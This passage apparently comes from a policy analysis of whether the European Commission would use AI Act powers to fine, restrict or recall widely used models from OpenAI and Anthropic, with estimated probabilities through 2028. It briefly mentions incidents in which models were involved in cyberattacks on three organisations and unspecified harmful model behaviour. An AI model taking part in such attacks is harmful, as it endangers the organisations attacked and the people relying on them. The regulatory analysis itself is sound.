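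Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined three organisations and several researchers in an open letter to EU leaders. They asked the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step the case requires, from evaluations to "market removal and fines", as Uuk summarises it. Two members out of 720 are not evidence that the Parliament as a whole wants a removal, but the letter gives the Commission's critics a simple standard for judging its response to the next incident.

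The Commission's own statements put pressure on it too. Regnier said in September that the AI Act was no longer just "rules on paper". Virkkunen said in October that a company should not market a system it calls very dangerous, although she suspected some such warnings were marketing. The Commission could hardly stay silent if a lab published test results showing that its new model could attack power grids and then released it without adequate safeguards.

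However, the Commission could also protect its reputation by fining the lab heavily or securing a strict commitment from it. Requesting removal might damage the Commission's credibility more than inaction would if the lab ignored the request for a year or persuaded a court to annul it.

### The case that a recall will never happen

Labs may replace their leading models before the Commission can finish the procedure. Sol was OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, and by 10 September ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra. A disputed removal request would realistically take 120 to 270 days. By then, the lab might have moved most customers to a new model. If that model came from a new training run, the Commission would need a new request and probably a new evaluation. The lab could then agree to withdraw the old model, which it was about to retire anyway.

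Taken together, the obstacles make a strong case for doubting that the EU would use these powers on a widely used model. The Commission cannot switch a model off itself, the fine for a provider that refuses may be smaller than a year's European sales, and thousands of companies would complain about their broken products. Officials who can get most of what they want through a commitment from the provider have little reason to take those risks.

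Some evidence supports this view, but it is limited. The Commission has sent only information requests to the two labs, even after several serious incidents. But it could hardly have completed a contested removal by December, so the lack of one is weak evidence of what it will do in 2027 or 2028. The argument from speed also fails if each new model has the same fault as the last. The Commission could then reuse much of its evidence, and the lab could no longer say that an upgrade had solved the problem.

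### The case that the threat works without a recall

A lab may spend money to avoid a recall even if it thinks one is unlikely. For the company with a turnover of €73 billion, a tenth of it from the EU, a 3 percent chance of losing a year of European sales has an expected cost of about €220 million. If the company would rather refuse and pay the maximum fine of about €2.2 billion, the expected cost falls to €66 million, which could still pay for a good deal of testing and monitoring.

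Customers may also react before regulators issue an order. Cornelißen advises project managers to list a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk and to try out a second supplier, although he considers a recall unlikely. If many companies did this, a lab under investigation would find it harder to keep its customers. That would give it a reason to settle quickly, even if it expected to win in court.

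TikTok suspended TikTok Lite's rewards programme two days after the Commission threatened an order, which remains the best evidence that a threat can be enough. But the Digital Services Act expressly gives the Commission an emergency power and lets it impose daily penalties. For models, the emergency power rests only on the Commission's own Proceedings Regulation, which a court might not accept, and the Commission probably cannot impose daily penalties.

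The evidence from AI labs is harder to interpret:

| What happened | Why it might show that the threat works | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic answered formal requests after the AI Office found their voluntary documents insufficient | Formal powers seem to produce answers that informal talks did not | The labs risked a fine for silence, whatever they thought about a recall, and the new answers may be insufficient too |
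| OpenAI promised in August to work with others on safer testing | The Commission's powers over models had just begun | The promise came before Regnier mentioned recalls, and OpenAI had its own reputation to repair |
| Anthropic resumed outside cybersecurity tests after adding safeguards | It changed its practice before continuing | It had disclosed attacks on three organisations and needed to prevent more, with or without the AI Act |

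The last example comes from a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS. According to the same report, OpenAI said in September that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour by its models. The AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents to the AI Office, so OpenAI was presumably talking about public disclosure or less serious cases. Even so, if the Act had firmly shaped the labs' habits, OpenAI would probably have said more about it.

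Better evidence would be a lab that delayed a release in the EU, or disabled a dangerous function there, and cited the AI Act. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, which shows that legal uncertainty can keep a model off the market without an order. But Meta's dispute was mainly about data protection, and withholding the model did not make it safer.

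There is fair evidence so far that the Commission's formal powers make labs answer questions, and very little evidence that the threat of a recall makes them build safer models. But outsiders would find it hard to tell if a threat had worked, because the lab would fix the problem and could present the fix as its own idea.

### How likely is each step?

The table gives rough estimates of what will happen by the end of 2028. They are judgements, not the output of a model or a survey. "Widely used" means that thousands of European companies depend on the model.

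| Step | Chance by the end of 2028 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission opens a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic | 85 percent | Bloomberg's sources expect one within weeks |
| A national authority bans or withdraws a little-known app | 80 percent | Some prohibited practices are easy to prove, and few customers would object |
| The Commission fines a large model provider | 45 percent | Late reports and missing documents are good evidence, but cases are slow |
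| A lab limits a widely used model in the EU after pressure from the Commission | 40 percent | It suits both sides better than a court case |
| The Commission formally requests a restriction on a widely used model | 15 percent | Labs will usually offer a restriction first |
| The Commission formally requests the full withdrawal or recall of a widely used model | 3 percent | It would need a grave danger that no milder measure could control |

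The first model the Commission tries to remove may therefore be a little-used one. A provider that had few European customers and ignored repeated requests would be an easier target than a popular lab that answered them all, because the Commission could show that milder steps had failed and few companies would lose a product they relied on. However, removing the model might achieve little if the provider had no assets in Europe or had already published the weights.

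Serious physical harm in Europe from a model already on sale would raise the estimated probability of full removal the most, especially if the lab admitted it could not prevent a repeat. The probability could then be well above 50 percent, though the lab might withdraw the model before the Commission asked. A good rival model would also make removal more likely, because hospitals and companies could switch to it within days. If every leading model had the same fault, the Commission's choice would be much harder, because removing only one would leave most of the danger and removing all of them would disrupt much of the economy.
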